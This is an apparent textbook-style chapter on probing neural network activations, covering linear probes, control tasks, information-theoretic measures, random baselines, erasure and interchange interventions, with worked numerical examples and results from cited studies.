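Each row of X is one activation, Y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the four points above, centred and labelled 1 and −1, the weights without a penalty are about (0.71, −0.43), in the direction (5, −3). With λ = 10 they are about (0.26, −0.13), close to (2, −1), the direction of the difference of means. A heavy penalty brings the ridge probe close to the difference of means, which will matter when researchers edit activations along the probe's direction.

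Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a network represents a property if the direction for another property overlaps with it. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and also adds (2, 2) or (−2, −2) depending on the topic. True statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the right direction for truth, but along it the false statement at (1, 2) scores higher than the true one at (−1, −2). Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which cancels the topic and separates the true statements from the false ones, although the network never adds anything in that direction. The most accurate weights therefore may not show how the network encodes the property.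 In practice, the difference of means may be only slightly less accurate. On the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, difference-of-means probes transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic ones.

### What a weighted sum cannot read

Linear probes cannot detect some properties, even when the activation contains all the information needed. For example, let x be 1 if a sentence has a plural subject and 0 if not, and let y be the same for its verb. The sentence has an agreement error, as in "the dogs barks", when exactly one of x and y is 1, a relation called exclusive-or.

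Suppose a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ reports an error whenever the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold t. There is no error at (0, 0), where the sum is 0, so t cannot be negative. There is an error at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so any weights that are correct for these three inputs also make the probe report an error at (1, 1), where there is none.

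One more unit solves the problem. Let z be x + y − 1, with negative totals replaced by zero, as in ordinary network units. The weights (1, 1, −2) now give the right answer every time:

| Subject plural (x) | Verb plural (y) | New unit (z) | x + y − 2z | Agreement error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The Othello result has the same form. A stone is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A network could represent whether a stone is "mine" or "yours" along one direction and whose turn it is along another, without having a direction for black.

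Trained networks often contain such extra dimensions. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that the exclusive-or of two features is commonly readable in language models, and argued that this could keep probes from transferring to other inputs. A probe for x fitted only to inputs where y is 0 could just as well have found the exclusive-or of x and y, since the two are equal on all of those inputs. It would then be wrong on every input where y is 1. In the paper's small network, reading the exclusive-or takes larger weights than reading x, so the usual penalties on large weights would favour x. Varying y in the fitting data is safer than relying on those penalties.

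### Why use such a weak reader?

The main argument for linear probes is that a network's layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily access whatever a linear probe can read. The final layer of a classifier or language model is also linear. Researchers have applied a language model's final weights to the outputs of its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the results already resemble predictions of the next word. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that constraints in the architecture make these layers linearly readable.

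The other argument for a linear probe is that it can compute less by itself. A probe with a middle layer could compute the agreement error from x and y itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers have favoured linear probes. Control tasks, the subject of the next section, measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

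The network, however, can compute more than weighted sums. Its next layer can compute z, and so use an agreement error that no linear probe can detect in the current layer. Some codes also have a shape that one direction does not capture. Lee and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still separate Monday from the other six days, but no single direction puts all seven in order, and the probe's success would not show that the days form a circle. Lee and colleagues also note that the mathematical arguments for linear codes mostly concern the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers.

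One response is to fit both linear and non-linear probes, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* does, and treat a large advantage for the non-linear probe as a sign of a non-linear code. This comparison is not fully reliable, because a non-linear probe can in principle represent anything a linear probe can, yet the non-linear probes in *How Context Shapes Truth* were less accurate than the linear (logistic) ones.

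### Grammaticality in 25 language models

Linguists have long disputed whether a system trained only to predict words can distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this distinction in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). They recorded the last layer's vector at the final punctuation mark and subtracted the average vector for that mark, so that a probe could not succeed just by telling full stops from question marks. They then fitted difference-of-means probes, usually to 1,600 sentences, and repeated most fits 100 times with different samples. A probe counted as successful if it did significantly better than probes fitted to shuffled labels and beat them by at least five percentage points on average.

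Most of the work went into transfer tests:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed examples from linguistics papers and a textbook | 67 English datasets, each built around one grammatical contrast | Success on 13% of datasets in the weakest model and 94% in the strongest |
| One contrast | The same contrast and 39 others | Success in 8% to 94% of tests, depending on the model |
| Improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Other contrasts | Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model |
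| Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |
| Grammaticality | Plausibility, truth, imageability and similar properties | Success in 11% of tests |
| English | German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin | Little loss in the Llama models, large losses in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B |

The test with reversed probabilities is the most informative, because a probe that had only learned to detect unlikely sentences would have learned the wrong rule from those examples and should have failed on new ones. Li and Kim also checked when the signal appears. In "these dogs likes to jump", the error first appears at "likes". Probes fitted to the word before the error stayed at chance level, but those fitted to the word that introduces it succeeded in all 25 models, though not on every contrast.

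The success rates overstate how accurate the probes are. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful English probes averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, and they deliberately chose a simple probe. Their results support a general signal for grammaticality in the larger models, but using that signal to classify individual sentences is unreliable with this method.

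In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained logistic probes to tell the originals from the copies. On benchmarks written by linguists, the probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. They were worse than the probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a probe for grammar should be. A probe trained on English in Gemma-2-9B scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. Even probes restricted to small random samples of units picked up some of the signal, which suggests a distributed code.

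### What success and failure show

If a probe succeeds on well-controlled data, the property is linearly readable from those activations. Lee and colleagues stress that this conclusion applies only to the model, layer, property and inputs tested. It does not show what the network does with the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

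A probe's failure is even weaker evidence than its success. The property may be absent, but it may also be present in a non-linear form, as with the agreement error, or at another layer or token. The probe may also have had too few training examples. Only repeated failures, across layers and with stronger probes that succeed on comparable properties, begin to suggest that the information is missing.

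Neither result shows what format the representation has. The grammaticality probes reduce each sentence to one number. A network could produce that number by building a full analysis of the sentence out of reusable parts, or by running many separate detectors for common errors that all push the activation in the same direction. Transfer between constructions is evidence against detectors that each have their own direction, but not against detectors that share one. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet connected the signal to a representation of sentence structure. A successful probe is therefore compatible with both Fodor and Pylyshyn's view and that of their opponents.

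## Checking that the probe is not doing the work itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may come more from its own training than from the network. For example, a probe for parts of speech may learn to recognise individual words. It could then score well on any layer that preserves the identity of the words, even if the network doesn't group nouns together.

### Random labels

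Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags that linguists had used to label a large collection of English sentences. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

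Their test case was ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One middle layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one learned meaningless tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its middle layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a percentage point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random values during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably increase selectivity.

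Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

However, accuracy on random tags also depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random tags, although it was the most selective of the methods compared in the paper's other tests. The paper attributes this score to the activations carrying the identity of each word, which is all that the random task requires. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning about one shortcut, and other experiments need other controls.

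*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

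### A network adds no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought it a mistake to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. They measured what an activation R tells us about a property T by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, before we see the activation, and H(T | R) is our uncertainty afterwards. A network computes its activations only from the sentence S, so they cannot contain more information about T than S does. They also cannot contain less if every sentence produces different activations, because we could then work back from the activations to the sentence. Two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vector of real numbers, so ELMo's activations contain exactly as much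 information about grammar as the printed sentence.

A strong enough probe can therefore recover anything the input determines. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe's average loss, in bits, is never below H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of it. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language.

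Their own experiment shows a limit of this argument. They compared BERT, another language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits initially, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector, and 0.23 bits given the BERT vector. In Turkish, BERT's vectors seemed to carry 0.13 bits less information than fastText's. The theory rules this out, because a BERT vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The estimate was wrong because the probes had to learn from a limited number of examples. The theorem assumes unlimited computational power and data for extracting the information, and the next layer of a network has neither.

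Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a rigorous measure of how easily a reader can extract information. One approach is to count only the information that a limited family of predictors can use. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that computation can increase this usable information even when it adds no information in the ordinary sense. The extra unit did this when it made the agreement error in "the dogs barks" linearly readable. On this view, probing measures how much a network has already processed information for its later layers to use.

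### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The higher the probability, the shorter the message. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the full message has to include it too.

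One method, called the variational code, sends the probe's weights and then the labels. The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

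where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the property is easy to read, the probe may already give the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on those 100. The other 900 labels then need about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe has to memorise individual cases, it might stay at chance until it has trained on 500 labels, and then reach 0.9. The total is then 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

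On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random tags. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code gave similar results. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

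The variational method also removes units that a probe does not need. On ELMo's first layer, it cut the probe's two middle layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length addresses Pimentel and colleagues' objection better than selectivity does, because it includes what the probe has to learn in the length without preventing the probe from learning it. But the result still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. A short code means that this probe can read the property easily, which makes it plausible, but not certain, that the network's next layer can too.

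### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was related to the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests on pure noise should produce about fifty false alarms.

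*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. This is possible because a random network still gives different words different vectors. The average vector for a sentence therefore reflects which words are in it, and a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review.

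Other studies had found the same effect. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, almost as high as on ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov found a clearer difference between trained and untrained layers when they measured description length. Encoding the labels of phrases, such as noun phrases, took 1,181 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 877 after an untrained layer and 603 after a trained one. The untrained layer helps because it mixes in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use.

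The remedy proposed in the salmon paper is to compare the trained network with many random copies of itself, and not with guessing. The researcher randomises the weights B times, fits a probe to each copy, and counts the number n of copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, 20 copies are enough to bring p below 0.05.

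The researchers applied this test to three earlier kinds of finding. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. To test probes for the latitude and longitude of places in the language model Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. A probe on the word vectors alone could predict about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the geographic information that the probe could read was already in the vectors for the names.

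Failing this test means that the trained layers have not made the information measurably easier to read than random layers would, though the information may still be present. Comparing against shuffled labels instead shows what a probe can achieve by chance, and comparing against a partly trained copy shows when in training a code appears.

Controls are also estimates and have their own errors. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a language model had seen certain test questions during training. Such a probe can succeed by picking up differences in topic or style between the suspect questions and the comparison set, so Braun estimated the effect of those differences and subtracted it. One result then looked significant, with p = 0.0075. But the estimate changed with the random split of the data, and when Braun accounted for this, p rose to 0.0745.

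### When random features are enough

Random networks may do even better as they get wider. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a layer with enough random units makes almost any smooth property of the input linearly readable. Suppose each unit computes a randomly chosen function of the input, and that some weighted average over all the units one might have drawn gives the property exactly. A layer of d units is a sample from these, and the error of a sample average shrinks as the sample grows. To read k properties with a mean squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

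d ≥ k K² c² / (ε δ)

where K limits the size of each unit's output and c measures how complicated the properties are in terms of the units' functions. Twice as many units will halve the error bound. The result is a warning about very wide layers, and does not say whether the several hundred numbers in a typical vision model's activation are enough.

A probe can therefore succeed on two very different arrangements of activations. Suppose a set of images varies in only two properties, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, so that the possible images form a square. A network could lay this square out as a flat sheet in activation space, with little other variation. Kutluozen and colleagues call this a linear world model, meaning that the activation is a weighted sum of the properties, plus a constant and a small remainder. The network could also bend the sheet through hundreds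 of dimensions but keep its projection onto one particular plane square. A linear probe could still read both properties from that projection.

They propose three tests to tell these apart. The first, reverse predictivity, predicts the activations from the properties. Forward R² is the share of the variation in the properties that an ordinary probe predicts from the activations, and reverse R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the properties predict. If two of ten units carry the two properties and the other eight vary just as much for unrelated reasons, forward R² is 1 but reverse R² is only 0.2.

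Two properties can account for at most two directions of variation, so the ceiling on reverse R² is the share of the total variation along the two directions in which the activations vary most. In the example with ten equally variable units, reverse R² and its ceiling are both 0.2, so the properties account for as much of the variation as they can. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report reverse R² both by itself and as a fraction of its ceiling.

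Spectral concentration uses only the leading directions of variation, as many as there are properties, and rescales them to count equally. It then measures how much of their variation the properties predict. The remaining test, transfer, checks whether a probe fitted under one condition works under another, such as a different style of drawing. A later section describes a related test that neuroscientists use on animals. Low scores on these tests rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but high scores do not prove that there is one.

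### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a small network whose inputs they controlled completely. They drew two numbers at random, scrambled them with 256 fixed cosine functions, and fed the results to the network. They left some copies of the network with random weights and trained others, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), to recover the two numbers through a linear output.

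By a width of about 100 units, forward R² for the random network was already close to 1, the same as for the trained ones. Its reverse R² levelled off at around 0.2. At a width of 1,024 the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the range used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
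| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.00 |

Reverse predictivity separates the networks best at this width. The other two tests worked well on narrower networks, but the random network scored closer to the others as it got wider. Weight decay probably matters because reading a property from a direction with little variation takes large output weights, and penalising those weights pushes the network to use more of its variation for the properties. Without the penalty, a network can output both numbers perfectly and still use much of its activation for something else.

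### Six vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six vision transformers on 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, half set underwater and half in the Wild West, each with four people and two animals. The properties probed were the twelve position coordinates of the people and animals. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the trained network and the second for a random copy. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when the researchers fitted the probe to one style and tested it on the other.

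| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
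| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly changes more than the forward probe suggests. For the base DINOv3 model, forward R² is about 1.4 times that of the random copy, but reverse R² is about eight times as high. But in these results positions account for at most 38% of the variation they could, far from the flat sheet in the simulation. Positions can be read better from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest, but they account for a smaller share of the largest model's variation. The transfer results are more mixed, since a random copy of CLIP does almost as well across styles as the trained model.

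Results were similar for photographs of celebrities. For 40 attributes such as hair colour, trained DINOv3 and CLIP models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and random copies 7–11%. On simpler images, the random copies sometimes scored higher. In one set of plain coloured shapes, reverse R² was 0.67 for a random DINOv3 and 0.11 for the trained one. The raw pixels scored 0.84, because little varies in such images except the properties being measured, and a network that stays close to its input also scores high. For two of the six pairings of model and image set, whether the trained or random network scored higher also depended on how the researchers turned the properties into numbers.

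These tests set a much higher standard than the linear representation hypothesis does. A general-purpose vision model has to represent far more than twelve coordinates, so there is no reason to expect those twelve to dominate its activations. A sentence-like representation does not require such dominance either, since the subject of a sentence could account for 1% of the variation and still be a reusable part. Transfer is the most relevant of the three tests to the dispute over inner sentences, because a part that works in only one context is not reusable. The other two are mainly useful for challenging the stronger claim that a probe has found the axes along which a network organises its inputs.

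### When a probe misses what is there

Probes can also fail to detect a property that the network represents, even when it represents the property linearly. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two units adds (1, 0) for an animal, (0, 1) for water and (0.7, 0.7) for night. A scene with none of these gives (0, 0), a night scene with no animal or water gives (0.7, 0.7), and an animal in water by day gives (1, 1). A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the two activations with a threshold, and any such sum has a value at (0.7, 0.7) between its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe that reports night for the night scene must therefore also report it for at least one of the other two, even though all eight combinations of the three concepts produce different activations.

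Fitting data that never combine two concepts don't reveal the problem. On such data, the weights (1, 1) with a threshold of 1.2 identify night perfectly, but they will also report night when an animal appears in water by day. A probe can thus pass an ordinary test and fail on new combinations because the concepts overlap, even if the network has separate codes for them. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest looking for overlapping concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

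A linear probe can also fail when a network encodes a property along a curve. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange numbers along a spiral when adding them, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it. Sometimes changing what the probe predicts solves the problem. Hue, for example, runs from red through the other colours and back to red, so a probe that predicts it as a single number from 0 to 1 makes errors at both ends. Two linear probes, one for the sine of the hue angle and one for the cosine, avoid these errors. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration do not help with this kind of failure, because they also give low scores to properties that a network encodes faithfully along a curve.

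The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer. Lee and colleagues report, for example, that sentiment becomes harder to read towards the end of a language model. The choice of vector within a layer matters too. DINOv3 produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. When Kutluozen and colleagues switched from the summary vector to the average of the patch vectors, forward R² for position rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the animals, which are small, but fell from 0.89 to 0.77 for the people.

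## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass all these controls and still read something that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose two units in a layer are both positive whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. If the next layer gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, only the first can influence the verb. A probe fitted to the second unit would be just as accurate as one fitted to the first, even though the network doesn't use the second unit. Unused information can be left over from earlier processing, or it can be a property that is merely correlated with something the network needs.

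*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looks for signs that language models represent options they do not choose. It separates recovering such an option from the activations from showing that the option guided the choice. The second finding requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Erasing a property

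Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the part of each activation that the probe reads. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

a′ = a − (w·a)w

With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation (2, 5, 1) becomes (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose dot product with w is zero. They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the rest of the network.

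Deleting directions harms a network's performance regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the network the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final step. If its accuracy recovered, the erasure had removed little else that the task required.

They tested the last layer of BERT, which predicted words correctly about 94% of the time before any erasure:

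| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
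| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. The test covered only the last layer, so BERT may have used the information in earlier ones. The input also included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, the same erasures lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so BERT may make some use of the information. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the erasure deleted nearly all of the layer's 768 dimensions, and random deletions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much the erasure affected BERT's predictions.

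### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a shorter version of this test that deletes only the direction of a single probe. If the network's accuracy falls, they conclude that the network used the property, and if it doesn't fall, they conclude that the network didn't use it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that both conclusions assume the deletion removed the property. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), so y is still present and a new probe can read it from the second copy. The network fails if its next layer reads the first copy and succeeds if it reads the second.

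Jiang trained five types of small network on three tasks that involve tracking something through a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), the combined result of a series of reorderings of three items, and how deeply a bracket is nested. The networks were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state at each token), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had four layers of 128 units, and Jiang trained four copies of each type for each task.

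In 58 of the 60 networks, a new probe trained after one direction was deleted came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Deleting the direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and reordering, which would normally suggest that they did not use the information. On bracket depth, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

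Jiang then used repeated erasure, deleting up to 100 directions, and measured the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance. On parity and reordering, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type lost 78–98% on average, compared with at most 3.9% after the same number of random deletions. On bracket depth, deleting 100 random directions was also destructive, so comparing losses after 32 deletions is fairer. At that point, the transformer had lost 83% and the two Mamba types 56% and 67%, compared with less than 4% after random deletions. The LSTM and GRU lost 28% and 14% from random deletions alone.

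These results point to the opposite conclusion from the single deletions, but they do not fully show that the networks fail because the information is gone. In many cases the erasure reached its limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. After erasure in the LSTMs trained on parity, new probes were still 86% accurate on average, yet the networks had lost 97% of their accuracy above chance. Those networks must have been sensitive to how the information was stored. In one Mamba network, erasing 23 directions reduced the probe to chance, but the network still solved the parity task. It may have stored the answer in a non-linear form, which this method cannot erase.

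Jiang also fine-tuned larger pretrained models on the tasks. In these models too, the layer where a property was easiest to read differed from the layer where deleting its direction did the most harm. In Pythia-160M, bracket depth was easiest to read at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most harm at layer 7.

### Swapping a component between two inputs

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than erasure, which only tests whether the network gets worse. Researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copy part of the source's activation into the base's, and let the network finish. If the copied part encodes a property, the network should behave as if only that property of the base had changed to the source's value. In 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* used such swaps in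 BERT to test whether a vector carried the relation between two words.

The part to copy need not be a single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that computes "P and Q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units have the values 0.94P − 0.34Q and 0.34P + 0.94Q, and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. In the base, only Q is true, and the activation is (−0.34, 0.94). In the source, both are true, and the activation is (0.60, 1.28). If the first unit encoded P, copying its value from the source into the base should change the answer to yes. But the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no.

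We can instead swap the component along a direction v of length 1:

a_new = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

For v = (0.94, 0.34), the dot product is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. The swap therefore adds v to the base, giving (0.60, 1.28), and the network now answers yes. P has its own direction, but that direction involves both units, as we would expect from a distributed code.

### Learning what to swap

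In the example we knew the right direction because we knew the weights. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by trial and error:

1. Researchers write down an algorithm that could solve the task, including its intermediate values, such as whether P is true.
2. They assign each intermediate value one or more dimensions of the activation, after a rotation that begins at random.
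3. They run the network on a base and a source, swap the dimensions for one value, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
4. They compare its output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such adjustments, they test the rotation on new pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The method also sets aside dimensions for activity irrelevant to the task, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Alpaca, a large language model, by learning how many dimensions to use for each value.

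Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take four items and judge whether the first two and the last two are alike, in that both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Alignment search found dimensions for both answers with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. There, it found dimensions for whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

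The dimensions behind the two perfect scores encoded their values in different ways. In the language model, the researchers could split the dimensions for entailment into one part for each word, so these dimensions encoded the pair of words rather than a relation between them. They could not split the dimensions for the match between two items in this way. Swaps can therefore show that some dimensions function as a value without showing how they encode it.

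### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Alignment search chooses a direction by the effect of changing it, whereas a probe chooses one by how well it predicts labels. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, and that the penalty on large weights causes much of the difference between them.

To see why, we can split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently, in the sense that their coordinates are uncorrelated. This lets us work out the probe's weight for each direction separately. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one of them and f_j the value to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The ridge probe chooses the weight w that minimises

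Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the value to predict, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A quiet direction, meaning one with little variance, can then receive a large weight even if its covariance is tiny.

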